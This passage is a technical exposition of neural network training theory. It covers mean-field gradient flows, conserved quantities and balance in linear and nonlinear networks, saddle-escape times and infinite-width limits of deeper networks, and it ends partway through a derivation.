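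The mean-field equation is a gradient flow that takes the cost of carrying into account. The Wasserstein distance between two populations is the least root-mean-square distance that neurons must travel to turn one into the other. If half the neurons have to move by two units and the rest can stay put, for example, the distance is √2. Over a short time τ, the flow goes to the population that minimises

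L(ρ) + (distance travelled)² / (2τ)

which is what makes it a Wasserstein gradient flow. It takes the steepest way down when distance means transport of neurons, and a loss that is convex under mixing need not be convex under transport.

As a result, the flow can stop before reaching a global minimum. It stops when Ψ has zero slope at every neuron, but a global minimum also requires every neuron to sit where Ψ is lowest. Mei and colleagues built an example in which training can meet the first condition without meeting the second. They trained a network of 800 neurons on 320-dimensional data, using an activation that falls and then rises, from random initial weights at two different scales. One run ended with a small error and the other with a large one. The mean-field equation predicted both outcomes, so it can be accurate even when training fails.

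### Why a diverse start helps

A data set with two points shows how training can get stuck and what prevents it. The inputs are x = 1 and x = −1, and the target is 1 for both. Each neuron computes a·ReLU(wx), so a neuron with positive w responds only to the first input and a neuron with negative w only to the second. All neurons start with a = 0. A fraction p of them start with w = −1, and the rest start with w = 1.

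Let s be the size of w for the neurons on the negative side. The output at x = −1 is g = p·a·s, and gradient flow gives

da/dt = ½(1 − g)s, ds/dt = ½(1 − g)a

As in the two-weight linear network, s² − a² keeps its starting value, here 1, so w never reaches zero and no neuron changes sides. The same algebra as before gives a closed equation:

dg/dt = ½√(p² + 4g²) (1 − g)

If p = 0, g stays at zero, so the network learns the first input perfectly but never learns the second. If p is positive, however small, g rises to 1. It reaches ½ at time 1.9 for p = 0.5, at 6.0 for p = 0.01 and at 10.6 for p = 0.0001. Having few neurons in the group adds little time because their weights grow exponentially until they make up for the shortage. For p = 0.01, a and s both end near 10, compared with 1.25 and 1.60 for p = 0.5.

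With random signs, all the neurons land on the same side with probability 1/16 for five neurons and 1/512 for ten. In the infinite-width limit, p is exactly ½ and this failure can't happen. Chizat and Bach (2018) show a similar effect on a harder problem in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, where they trained a ReLU network to imitate another one with four neurons. Training failed with five neurons and succeeded with ten and 100.

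Their theorem extends the reasoning to general data and convex losses. Suppose training converges to a population that is not optimal. Then Ψ is negative for some setting θ, so adding neurons there would lower the loss. Doubling all the weights of a ReLU neuron without a separate bias quadruples its contribution, and Ψ with it. Ψ is therefore negative along the whole ray from the origin through θ and falls further with distance. Any neuron pointing close enough to the direction in which Ψ falls fastest grows exponentially, which contradicts the assumption that training converged.

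The argument needs at least one neuron in the neglected direction. Chizat and Bach guarantee this by requiring the starting distribution to cover a set that surrounds the origin, such as a sphere, so that every path from near the origin to far away crosses it. The flow moves this set continuously and can't tear a hole in it, so neurons remain in every direction at every finite time, though some directions may empty out in the limit of infinite time. With sigmoid activations, a neuron's output is proportional to its outgoing weight a but not to its incoming weights. It is then enough to start with every a at zero and the incoming weights spread over all possible values, and the neglected neurons grow at least linearly instead of exponentially.

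Chizat and Bach prove that if the flow converges, its limit is a global minimum. They could not prove that it converges, although they expect it to. They also need a technical smoothness condition that is hard to check, and they replace the usual ReLU weights with signed squares because the kink in ReLU leaves the flow undefined. The theorem does not give the training time or the number of neurons needed.

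Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden reach a similar conclusion by arguments they describe as formal rather than fully rigorous. They assume that the network can represent the target and that any nonzero error correlates with some possible neuron. If the flow converges from a diverse start, the final error correlates with no neuron, so it must be zero. In *A Rigorous Framework for the Mean Field Limit of Multilayer Neural Networks*, Nguyen and Pham (2021) later proved global convergence for some nonconvex losses by combining diversity with the ability of wide networks to approximate any function. They replace the technical smoothness condition with an assumption about how the gradient updates converge. This assumption is also hard to verify, but they show that it is necessary. Convexity therefore seems to matter less here than keeping neurons available in every direction.

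### What added noise buys

One can also keep the population diverse by shaking it. Mei and colleagues studied a version of gradient descent that adds a small random kick to every weight at every step, together with weight decay of strength λ. In the limit, the kicks make the population spread out like heat:

∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ ∇Ψ_λ) + (1/β) Δρ

Here Ψ_λ is Ψ plus (λ/2)|θ|², and a larger β means less noise. This is mean-field Langevin dynamics. Instead of the loss alone, it minimises a free energy:

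L(ρ) + (λ/2) × (average of |θ|²) − (1/β) × (entropy of ρ)

The entropy is larger when the population is more spread out. Including the entropy gives the free energy a single minimum, where the density is proportional to exp(−βΨ_λ). This density is positive everywhere, so there are neurons at every possible setting of the weights.

Mei and colleagues proved that the flow converges to this minimum from any start with finite free energy, provided that V and U are smooth enough. The noise therefore removes the need to assume, as the noiseless theorem does, that the start surrounds the origin, that each neuron's contribution scales with its weights, and that the flow converges.

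In exchange, training ends at a slightly different optimum. The excess in the regularised loss is at most proportional to D/β, where D is the number of weights per neuron, so the noise must shrink as D grows to keep this bound small. The flow may also be slow, since Mei and colleagues' proof suggests a time T that can grow exponentially with D, though not with the number of neurons. Their theorem requires a width of order D·e^(CT) for some constant C, which is doubly exponential in D if T is exponential. These are guarantees from 2018, not measurements of what networks need, and later work has sought better ones. *Mean-Field Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks: Global Optimality with Linear Convergence Rates* (2022) is one example, where "linear" means that the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor per unit of time.

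### How wide, and for how long

A prediction for infinitely many neurons is useful only if finite networks stay close to it. Mei and colleagues bounded the gap for a fixed training time T, with bounded activations and labels, smooth gradients, and fresh data at every step. Apart from logarithmic terms, the bound is proportional to

e^(CT) √(D/N)

as long as the learning rate is small enough. For a fixed T, doubling the dimension means roughly doubling the number of neurons, which is mild.

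Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2018), in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*, proved convergence to the same kind of limit without assuming that the network's gradients are bounded. Their proof requires a bounded, twice-differentiable activation, which allows tanh but not ReLU, and data with finite fourth moments. Over any fixed training time, a randomly initialised network trained on randomly drawn examples approaches a deterministic model as it gets wider, and the weights of any few neurons become independent of one another, a property called propagation of chaos. Their main theorems don't address whether the limit reaches a global minimum or how fast the gap closes. In an experiment on handwritten digits, however, they found nearly identical distributions of outgoing weights at 10,000, 100,000 and 250,000 neurons.

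Some of the finite-width error disappears during training. In the two-point example with N neurons, the share p typically differs from ½ by about 1/(2√N). This changes how fast the network learns but not the solution it reaches, as long as both sides have at least one neuron. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden found the same pattern more generally, with the output fluctuating by about 1/√N during training and the error shrinking to order 1/N by the end under certain conditions.

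The factor e^(CT) is more troublesome, because it stays polynomial in the dimension d only if the training time T grows no faster than log d, and many problems need longer training. A standard test case is the single-index target, which depends on the input only through its component along one unknown direction. If that direction is hard to detect at the start, the training time needed grows as a power of d, and the general bound then requires exponentially many neurons.

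*Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (Glasgow, Wu and Bruna, 2025) removes this obstacle for single-index targets that the network can represent. The sensitivity of a neuron's velocity to its position determines how quickly two nearly identical neurons drift apart. In general, this sensitivity can stay large throughout training, which produces an exponential in T. For these targets, the paper shows that it is at most a constant times the neuron's speed. Roughly speaking, small errors then grow with the distance a neuron travels rather than the time it takes, so a long period of slow movement near the start adds little error. Polynomially many neurons are enough to track the mean-field equation throughout training.

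That result concerns how closely a finite network follows the limit, not how fast the limit itself converges. Without noise, the general theorems of 2018 give no rate of convergence. But in Mei and colleagues' task with two clouds, if the dimension d is large and the network has enough neurons for that dimension, a suitable initialization brings the error close to its minimum in a number of steps that is proportional to d and doesn't depend on the number of neurons. Nguyen and Pham also cite later two-layer results, including one with a potentially exponential rate and another in which the required width doesn't depend on the dimension.

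### Learning features first, overfitting later

The mean-field equation averages over all possible data, or equivalently assumes that training never uses an example twice. A network then can't overfit, because training error and test error are the same. In practice, networks often see the same examples many times, and a large enough network can eventually memorise them, including their noise.

*Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) follows training on a fixed data set from beginning to end. The network has m neurons and learns from n noisy examples in d dimensions, with n/(md) held constant while all three numbers are large. The inputs are random Gaussian vectors, and the target is again a single-index function. The paper uses dynamical mean-field theory, a technique from physics that replaces many interacting variables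 with a smaller set of self-consistent equations.

If the outgoing weights start small and the network has more parameters than there are examples, training has three stages:

| Training time | Training error | Test error | Total size of outgoing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Falls | Falls with it | Stays of order 1 |
| Between 1 and m | Falls slowly | Stays roughly constant | Grows, but stays well below √m |
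| Order m and beyond | Falls to zero | Rises | Reaches order √m |

During the first stage, the network learns the hidden direction, and the ordinary mean-field equation describes its training. In the last stage, it fits the noise in the labels and loses the direction, which Montanari and Urbani call feature unlearning. The test error ends at the value that a kernel method with a fixed, data-independent kernel would reach. Feature-learning and kernel accounts can therefore both apply to the same wide network, at different stages of training.

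Here, a larger network overfits later if the ratio of neurons to examples stays constant. With ten times as many of each, feature learning takes about as long as before, but overfitting starts about ten times later, leaving a long interval in which one can safely stop training. The benefit depends on a small initialization, because the bias towards simple functions disappears if the network is already complex when training begins.

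The equations are exact for a modified problem, in which Montanari and Urbani replace the network's error on each example with a Gaussian random function that has the same mean and covariance. They report that the predictions match actual networks well, and they prove two simpler results that support the separation of timescales. The data are still far simpler than images or text. Montanari and Urbani expect the same qualitative picture for targets that depend on two or more directions, but they leave the full analysis to later work because training on such targets may take a time that grows with log d.

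Urbani (2026), in *Theory of learning of high-dimensional controlled non-linear dynamical systems (I)*, cites this work as a proposed solution for nonlinear two-layer networks and calls the training dynamics of deeper networks an open challenge. Nguyen and Pham explain that exchangeability is harder to use in deeper networks because neurons are swapped separately within each hidden layer, and a weight between two hidden layers belongs to a neuron in each.

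## What an activation function does to the deep linear solution

The solution of deep linear networks relies on conserved matrices, an end-to-end matrix, and data that enter only through covariances, which are averages of products of two numbers. An activation function between the layers disrupts all three. ReLU disrupts them less than tanh does because it consists of two straight pieces. But when the weights are close to zero, a smooth activation such as tanh is nearly linear, and recent work uses this to recover part of the linear theory for the start of training.

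### Fewer symmetries, fewer conserved quantities

The conserved quantities of a linear network come from its symmetries, which are continuous changes to the weights that leave the function the network computes unchanged. The loss is flat along such a change, so gradient flow, which follows the slope of the loss, always moves perpendicular to it. If the direction of the change is always the gradient of some function h of the weights, then h keeps its starting value throughout training.

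In the network uvx, for example, raising u by a tiny percentage and lowering v by the same percentage moves the weights in the direction (u, −v), which is the gradient of ½(u² − v²). The loss doesn't change to first order in this direction, so gradient flow keeps u² − v² constant.

For two weight matrices with d hidden neurons between them, the corresponding change replaces W₁ with (I + sS)W₁ and W₂ with W₂(I − sS), where I is the identity matrix, s is tiny and S is any d×d matrix. If S is symmetric, the direction of this change is the gradient of half the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of S(W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂). Trying every symmetric S gives every entry of the conserved matrix. If S is antisymmetric, the change is a rotation of the hidden layer. No suitable h exists in this case, because h would have to keep increasing as the rotation continued, yet the rotation can bring the weights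 back to where they started. The 4,950 dimensions of rotation in a layer of 100 neurons therefore give no conserved numbers.

With ReLU, the only continuous symmetry is the rescaling of single neurons, so S must be diagonal. The sign flips and swaps of a tanh network are jumps, not continuous changes, so they give no conserved quantity. For a hidden layer of 100 neurons, the count is:

| Activation | Dimensions of continuous symmetry | Conserved object | Conserved numbers |
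|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | A symmetric matrix | 5,050 |
| ReLU | 100 | The diagonal of that matrix | 100 |
| tanh | 0 | Generally none | 0 |

A missing symmetry does not by itself prove that nothing is conserved. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023), in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, give a direct test. For each input, list the slopes of the network's output with respect to its weights. A function h keeps its value for every data set only if its gradient is perpendicular to all of these lists. For uvx the list is (vx, ux), which points along the same line for every x and leaves one perpendicular direction free. For the tanh neuron u·tanh(vx) it is

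(tanh(vx), ux(1 − tanh²(vx)))

At u = 1 and v = 0.5, this gives (0.46, 0.79) for x = 1 and (0.76, 0.84) for x = 2. The two lists point in different directions, so they span the whole plane and there is no conserved quantity. The same is true at almost every other setting of u and v. A wider tanh layer also has no conserved quantity if the lists for different inputs span its whole weight space.

Marcotte and colleagues also prove that two-layer linear networks, and two-layer ReLU networks without biases, have no conserved quantities beyond the known ones. In the linear case, some of these may be redundant. For example, with 10 inputs, 10 outputs and 100 hidden neurons, only 1,810 of the 5,050 known quantities are independent.

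These counts are for gradient flow. In practical training, finite steps and random batches of examples make the conservation approximate. Many training methods also use momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2024), in *Keep the Momentum*, find that a two-layer ReLU network trained with momentum has no conserved quantities. With momentum, a linear network with a small enough hidden layer of r neurons has r(r − 1)/2 conserved quantities, or 4,950 for r = 100. These new quantities depend on how fast the weights are moving and resemble angular momentum, so there is one for each independent rotation in r dimensions.

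### No end-to-end matrix

With an activation function, the product W₂W₁ no longer determines the function the network computes. For example, a network can have one input x, one output and two hidden ReLU neurons, with incoming weights 1 and −1 and outgoing weights 1 and 1. The product is 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0, so the network would output zero for every input without the activation, but with ReLU it outputs |x|.

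ReLU networks have a partial substitute. On a given input, each ReLU neuron is either off, and outputs zero, or on, and passes its total through unchanged. We can therefore compute the output by taking each path from an input to the output whose neurons are all on, multiplying the input by the weights along that path, and adding up the results. In the example, the products of the weights along the two paths are 1 and −1. When x is positive, only the first path is on and the output is x. When x is negative, only the second is on and the output is −x.

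The path-lifting is the map from the weights to the list of all path products. As long as no neuron switches on or off for any training example, the loss depends on the weights only through the path products. In their 2025 paper on intrinsic dynamics, Marcotte and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the path products obey a closed equation at any depth and for a dense set of starting weights. In a fully connected network with at least two neurons in every layer, the result holds if at most one starting weight is exactly zero, which is true of a random start.

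This may look surprising, because random starts almost never give a closed equation for the end-to-end matrix of a linear network. But the path products contain far more information. Together with the conserved numbers, they determine the weights. For a single ReLU neuron with incoming weight v and outgoing weight u, the product p = uv and the conserved λ = u² − v² give

u² = (λ + √(λ² + 4p²)) / 2

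and the starting signs settle the rest. In a linear network, by contrast, the end-to-end matrix and the conserved numbers generally leave the weights undetermined.

The path products retain almost all the information in the weights, so their equation is hardly simpler than the original ones. A network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs has 2,000 weights. Without activations, its end-to-end matrix has 100 entries. With ReLU, it has 10,000 path products with 1,900 degrees of freedom, which is the number of weights minus one for each hidden neuron. With a second hidden layer of 100 neurons, the network has 12,000 weights and a million path products with 11,800 degrees of freedom.

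Marcotte and colleagues write out the equation for networks with three layers of weights, one input and one output. Even there, its coefficients are the squares of the first-layer and last-layer weights, and finding them means solving coupled quadratic equations. They also prove that the path products of a deep ReLU network give exactly one conserved number per hidden neuron and no others.

The equation holds only until a neuron turns on or off for some training example. A different set of paths then contributes, and a different equation applies. With 100 hidden neurons and 1,000 examples, there are 100,000 on/off states to track, and these states make a ReLU network nonlinear in its input. The path-lifting therefore describes training while the on/off pattern is fixed, but it does not give a formula that covers changes in the pattern.

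*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) also identifies the lack of universal training invariants as the key challenge in describing which features a two-layer network learns. Most earlier work compensated with assumptions about the data, such as that the inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another. The paper avoids such assumptions by approximating the dynamics while the weights are small, but it does not explicitly describe the learned features.

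### More of the data matters

A linear network trained on squared error responds to its data only through the averages E[xxᵀ] and E[yxᵀ]. A single tanh neuron with output tanh(wx) already needs more. For small z, tanh z ≈ z − z³/3 and its slope is approximately 1 − z². Substituting both into the neuron's equation of motion gives

dw/dt = E[xy] − wE[x²] − w²E[x³y] + (4/3)w³E[x⁴] + …

The series is infinite. Its first two terms are those of the linear neuron, and each later term contains a higher moment, which is an average of a product of more factors.

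These moments affect where training stops as well as how fast it goes. Consider two data sets, both with the target y = 0.4x. In the first, x is 1 or −1 with equal probability. In the second, x is 2 or −2 with probability 1/8 each and zero otherwise. Both have E[x²] = 1 and E[xy] = 0.4, so a linear neuron follows the same training curve on each and ends at w = 0.4. A tanh neuron ends at w ≈ 0.42 on the first, where tanh(w) = 0.4, and at w ≈ 0.55 on the second, where tanh(2w) = 0.8.

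The number of moments grows quickly with the number of inputs. A data set with 100 inputs has 5,050 different second moments and about 4.4 million fourth moments. If the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, their covariances determine all their higher moments, which is one reason so many exact results assume Gaussian data.

Higher moments matter less when the weights are small. At w = 0.01, the factor w² in front of E[x³y] is 0.0001, so unless the data contain extreme values, the neuron initially responds almost entirely to E[xy]. A smooth activation also disturbs the balance between layers only slightly when the weights are near zero.

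### How quickly balance drifts

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, derive an exact formula for this disturbance. The case of one hidden neuron, with output uσ(vx), contains the main idea. Let e be the slope of the loss with respect to the output, which for half the squared error is the output minus the right answer. Gradient flow gives

du/dt = −E[e σ(vx)]

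dv/dt = −E[e u σ′(vx) x]

Multiply the first equation by 2u and the second by 2v, then subtract. With z = vx, the result is

d(u² − v²)/dt = 2E[e u (zσ′(z) − σ(z))]

The quantity zσ′(z) − σ(z) is the homogeneity defect. It compares two ways of strengthening the neuron by a small percentage: scaling what goes into the activation changes the result by zσ′(z), while scaling what comes out changes it by σ(z). Without an activation, the two are equal. They are also equal for ReLU, except at its kink, where the slope is undefined. For tanh near zero, the defect is

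z(1 − z²) − (z − z³/3) = −(2/3)z³

The drift is very slow at first because the defect is roughly proportional to z³ when z is small. The defect is 0.7% of tanh z at z = 0.1 and 45% at z = 1. If every input is 1 or −1 and the two weights start equal and very close to zero, u² − v² is only about 0.3% of u² by the time u reaches 0.1. If training strengthens the neuron, the drift favours the outgoing weight, because changes in the incoming weight have less effect on the output as tanh levels off.

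The formula extends to any two neighbouring layers of a deep network. Write ‖W‖² for the sum of the squared entries of W, zⱼ for the total that enters neuron j of the layer between W_ℓ and W_ℓ₊₁, and eⱼ for the slope of the loss with respect to that neuron's output. Then

d(‖W_ℓ₊₁‖² − ‖W_ℓ‖²)/dt = 2E[Σⱼ eⱼ (zⱼσ′(zⱼ) − σ(zⱼ))]

This holds for any smooth activation and any differentiable loss, and it does not require a particular distribution of inputs.

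Rawal and DeWeese also give a version for the whole matrix W_ℓ₊₁ᵀW_ℓ₊₁ − W_ℓW_ℓᵀ. The drift of its entry for neurons i and j depends on σ′(zᵢ)zⱼ − σ(zⱼ) and on the same expression with i and j swapped. Without an activation, both expressions are zero for every pair. With ReLU, they are zero when i = j, but not when one neuron is on and the other is off: for zᵢ = 1 and zⱼ = −1, the first expression is −1. With tanh, even the diagonal entries drift. This explains why the earlier table lists the full matrix as conserved for linear networks, only the diagonal for ReLU, and no exact law for tanh.

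### How long the first plateau lasts

Approximate balance is enough to predict how long a deep nonlinear network stays near zero at the start of training. Rawal and DeWeese consider networks with one output, trained on squared error, in which the weights of the first r layers start at a small scale ε and the other layers start at ordinary size. They define the escape time as the time the small layers take to reach a fixed, still small threshold, and they write Γ for the length of the vector E[yx]. For a given problem, as ε shrinks, the escape time is proportional to

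- 1/Γ if r = 1
- log(1/ε)/Γ if r = 2
- ε^(−(r−2))/Γ if r ≥ 3

The same powers appear in a chain of single linear neurons. If r equal weights w are small and the product of the others is κ, each small weight initially obeys dw/dt = κΓw^(r−1), because its slope contains the other r − 1 small weights as factors. With κΓ = 1, the times to reach w = 0.1 are:

| Number of small layers | Start at 0.01 | Start at 0.001 |
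|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 90 | 990 |
| 4 | 4,950 | 499,950 |

Total depth, width and the choice of smooth activation affect only the constant of proportionality. The waiting time for a 20-layer network with two small layers therefore grows only logarithmically as ε shrinks, whereas for a four-layer network in which every layer is small it grows in proportion to 1/ε². In deep linear networks that start uniformly small, r is the total number of layers.

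The proof reduces the network to one growing signal. While the weights are small, each activation multiplies its input by roughly σ′(0), so the network is nearly linear. Each layer's gradient then has approximately rank one and strengthens the same route from input to output. Because balance drifts slowly, the small layers grow together, and the ordinary-sized layers hardly move. A stronger first layer increases the overlap between the network's output and the target, which strengthens the first layer further. The difficult part is showing that none of these approximations breaks down before the escape. Rawal and DeWeese consider the first moment at which one could fail and show that the others rule this out.

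Because of Γ, nonlinear features can slow each other's learning when the target is a sum of several of them. Each feature depends on the input along one direction and contributes a vector to E[yx], and these vectors can cancel. For two equally strong features and whitened inputs, the theory predicts an escape about 11 times slower if their directions are 170 degrees apart than if they coincide. The features also emerge together, in proportions that the data and target fix in advance. A linear network with several outputs learns its components one by one, but this difference comes from the number of outputs, not the activation. With a single output, E[yx] is one vector, so a linear network would also have only one component to learn.

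In experiments with tanh networks, Rawal and DeWeese fitted the constant of proportionality at one starting scale for each r from 1 to 6, then closely predicted the escape times at the other scales. In a separate comparison of signal measures, Γ gave an average error of 0.81% on held-out conditions, while measures that ignored the angles between features were off by 38% to 49%. The predictions also held for inputs from MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (images of objects). When the target was a single number built from the class labels, one calibration on MNIST also predicted escape times on CIFAR-10. Replacing gradient flow with ordinary gradient descent or random batches made little difference. The theory doesn't determine the constant, so these experiments test only how the escape time scales with ε and Γ.

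The theorem requires a smooth activation that passes through the origin with positive slope. Tanh and the smooth ReLU relatives GELU and SiLU qualify, but ReLU does not. Γ must also be positive. In a parity task on two random bits coded as ±1, the target x₁x₂ is uncorrelated with either bit, so Γ is zero and the theorem gives no escape time. The weights must also stay small enough for the linear approximation to hold, which for tanh and d whitened inputs means well below 1/√d.

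The theorem's most important restriction is that it covers training only up to the first escape. Until then, the network behaves almost linearly, and growth along its leading direction can remove at most the part of the loss that a linear function could remove, so the nonlinear part of the target remains to be learned. By the time of escape, the small layers have grown to the threshold size in at least one direction, so we can't simply repeat the argument. Rawal and DeWeese leave open whether the network then reaches further plateaus and whether it learns the nonlinear features one at a time.

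### Plateaus in ReLU networks and other architectures

ReLU has no linear approximation at zero, however small the weights are. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) uses its rescaling property instead. Doubling all the weights of a bias-free ReLU network with L weight matrices multiplies its output by 2^L. When the weights are near zero, the part of the loss that drives training is proportional to the output, so one can separate the weights' overall size from their direction (their sizes relative to one another).

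When the weights are tiny, their direction changes much faster than their size. If the direction settles, it settles on an escape direction, along which the weights then grow in fixed proportion to one another. The growth time scales as log(1/ε) for two weight matrices and as ε^(−(L−2)) for L > 2, the same scaling that Rawal and DeWeese found for smooth activations when every layer is small.

In deep linear networks, and in known results for smooth activations, every weight matrix has approximately rank one at the first escape. Along the fastest escape direction of a deep ReLU network, the first few layers can have higher rank. Bantzis and colleagues prove that the later layers come closer to rank one with depth and that their ReLUs have less and less effect. They also construct a data set for which the first matrix has rank two and the rest have rank one.

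Their bound is of little use for networks of ordinary depth. It limits how much of a layer's total squared strength can lie outside its strongest component, but the limit drops below 100% only after layer 81c², where c depends on the data and the escape speed. With c = 1, the bound doesn't restrict the first 81 layers at all. Training may also converge to a slower escape direction than the one in the theorem.

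Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that later plateaus arise as training visits a sequence of saddles, as in linear networks, but with bottleneck rank gradually increasing instead of ordinary rank. A function's bottleneck rank is the smallest number of intermediate values needed to compute it as one piecewise linear function followed by another. Experiments with deep ReLU networks show several plateaus, but the theorem covers only the departure from the first saddle.

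The weights of attention layers, which let a language model combine information from different positions in a text, can also leave zero in stages. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses a simple attention model with small starting weights. The weights outside the attention mechanism approach rank one in a time of order log(1/ε), while the query and key weights, which determine how much each position draws on the others, remain of order ε because the linear term in their equation of motion vanishes at zero. According to Rawal and DeWeese, a 2026 paper by Zhang, Saxe and Latham explains staged learning in linear, ReLU, convolutional and attention networks alike as movement between invariant manifolds. Such accounts explain why the stages occur, but Rawal and DeWeese considered the length of the first stage in deep nonlinear networks an open problem before their own work.

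Nonlinear networks can also share less familiar behaviour with linear ones. Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026), in *The Accuracy Well*, found that when training starts from small weights, classification accuracy often rises early, then falls, and recovers much later. The loss barely changes before the early rise. This is possible because a classifier picks the class with the highest score, so tiny scores can be in the right order long before they reach the right size.

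In two-layer linear networks, the fall in accuracy occurs because components grow at different rates. At first, the scores reflect the whole target. Then the strongest component outgrows the others and may put the classes in the wrong order until the others catch up. For one synthetic task, Gusev and colleagues prove that accuracy approaches 100%, falls to zero and returns to 100% in a suitable limit. They observed the same kind of rise and fall in ReLU networks on MNIST and in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Near the low point in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, fewer neurons contributed to the differences between classes, and the network predicted fewer classes. This resembles the linear mechanism, but Gusev and colleagues do not claim that the same decomposition into components explains it. The effect is not universal, since it also depends on depth and on the target.

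### What could replace balance

Menon also reports a resemblance to deep linear networks, from classroom experiments in which neural networks learned random functions on a line. The networks fitted coarse features before fine ones, with sudden jumps in scale that he compares to the jumps in rank of a deep linear network. He conjectures that the two kinds of network are more alike than one would naively expect.

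But none of the results for nonlinear networks gives a closed equation for the function itself, as balance did in the linear case. Setting the conserved numbers of a ReLU network to zero only makes each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have equal sums of squares. The remaining equation is closed, but it has almost as many variables as there are weights and holds only between switches. For smooth activations, Rawal and DeWeese's approximate balance lasts long enough to describe the first escape, but it becomes less accurate as the activations become noticeably nonlinear.

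Menon points out that the geometric picture, in which many weight settings produce the same function, carries over to deep learning, but that nobody yet knows what form balance must take there. He suggests it might be a local equilibrium between neighbouring parts of the network along its depth, though he calls the mathematical form of this idea "elusive".

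## What extra layers do to the mean-field limit

The mean-field equation handles activation functions, but only in networks with one hidden layer. Since 2019, several groups have derived infinite-width limits for deeper networks. These limits differ greatly depending on how the weights are scaled with width. Under one scaling, the middle layers lose nearly all their variety, and under another, the hidden features never change. A third scaling avoids both problems, but solving its equations can take more computation than training the network.

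### A weight that belongs to two neurons

A network with hidden layers of N₁ and N₂ neurons computes

f(x) = (1/N₂) Σᵢ cᵢ σ(Zᵢ(x)), where Zᵢ(x) = (1/N₁) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ σ(wⱼ·x)

The weights wⱼ belong to neuron j of the first hidden layer, and cᵢ belongs to neuron i of the second. A middle weight Wᵢⱼ belongs to both neurons, so it isn't clear what the distribution used for one hidden layer should now describe.

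The distribution of the entries in the middle weight matrix W does not by itself determine the function the network computes, because their arrangement also matters. Swapping two neurons in the first hidden layer swaps two columns of W, and swapping two in the second swaps two rows, but neither swap moves an entry on its own. For example, suppose W is a 2×2 matrix with two entries equal to 1 and two equal to 0, and the first hidden layer outputs h₁ and h₂. If the ones share a row, the inputs to the second layer are (h₁ + h₂)/2 and 0. If they lie on a diagonal, the inputs are h₁/2 and h₂/2. If they share the first column, both inputs are h₁/2.

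The output is also no longer linear in the population of first-layer neurons. Suppose one population gives a tanh neuron in the second layer an input of 2, and another gives it an input of 0. An equal mixture of the two gives it an input of 1, so the neuron outputs tanh(1) ≈ 0.76, whereas the average of the two outputs is 0.48. The loss therefore need not be convex in that population, and the convexity arguments for one hidden layer don't apply.

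In *Mean Field Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Sirignano and Spiliopoulos tried the obvious ways of defining a distribution. One can describe each first-layer neuron by its own weights and its connections to all N₂ neurons in the second layer, but then the number of dimensions grows with N₂. One can instead describe a second-layer neuron by the distribution of the neurons it connects to, but updating those neurons requires the distribution of the neurons that they connect to, and so on. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos found no finite number of nested distributions that gives a closed equation.

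### Three repairs

The main repairs all divide by the width in every layer, as the formula above does, and raise the learning rates to compensate. Without higher learning rates, a very wide network would hardly train, because the slope of the loss with respect to a middle weight contains the factor 1/(N₁N₂). Sirignano and Spiliopoulos trained a ten-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 that reached high test accuracy with the scaled learning rates and stayed at very low accuracy without them.

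*Mean Field Limit of the Learning Dynamics of Multilayer Neural Networks* (Nguyen, 2019) gave early evidence that a limit of this kind exists. Nguyen derived one by a non-rigorous argument and trained four-layer networks on MNIST with 100 to 1,600 neurons in each hidden layer. The training curves of the wider networks nearly coincided.

Araújo and co-authors rigorously derived the mean-field limit for networks with more layers in 2019 by following paths through the network. A path consists of one neuron from each layer and the weights that connect them, and the limit describes how the distribution over paths changes. Their proof requires the first and last layers to stay untrained.

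Sirignano and Spiliopoulos train every layer but let the widths grow one at a time. They first send N₁ to infinity with N₂ fixed. This keeps the number of dimensions fixed, so the one-hidden-layer method applies. They then write each weight as a function of starting values. A middle weight at time t depends only on its own starting value and on the starting weights of the two neurons it connects. This description does not involve N₂, so N₂ can then go to infinity, and the error in the output is at most proportional to 1/√N₂. They give the equations they expect for three hidden layers but leave the proof to the reader. A limit taken in this order does not directly describe a network whose layers are equally wide.

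Nguyen and Pham removed both restrictions with what they call a neuronal embedding. They give every neuron a permanent label, drawn at random from a fixed set of labels for its layer. A middle weight is then a function W(t, c₁, c₂) of time and two labels. Training changes the function but never the labels. In the limit, averages over labels replace sums over neurons:

Z(t, x, c₂) = average over c₁ of W(t, c₁, c₂) σ(w(t, c₁)·x)

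Each weight function obeys an ordinary differential equation, which is the usual gradient rule with its sums replaced in the same way. A finite network fits the same description, with the numbers 1 to N as labels. With one hidden layer, the construction reduces to the earlier mean-field equation.

| Repair | What it follows | Allowed starting weights | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Araújo and co-authors | Distribution over paths | Independent | First and last layers stay untrained |
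| Sirignano and Spiliopoulos | Each weight as a function of its start | Independent | Widths grow one after another |
| Nguyen and Pham | Weight functions on fixed labels | Independent or correlated | Fixed training time |

Nguyen and Pham also bound the gap between a finite network and its limit. Over a fixed training time, the bound shrinks as a power of the smallest hidden width, apart from logarithmic terms. They do not work out the power in general, but in an earlier version of their paper they obtained 1/√N when the starting weights beyond the first layer are bounded.

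### Why independent starting weights make the middle layers collapse

Networks usually start from i.i.d. initialization, in which every weight in a layer is drawn independently from the same distribution. With the scaling above and at least three hidden layers, this initialization has a drastic effect, which we can explain by following the averages.

Take a network with three hidden layers and no biases. Let hⱼ(x) be the output of neuron j in the first hidden layer, W the weights from the first hidden layer to the second, and V the weights from the second to the third. The input to neuron i of the second layer is

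Zᵢ(x) = (1/N₁) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ hⱼ(x)
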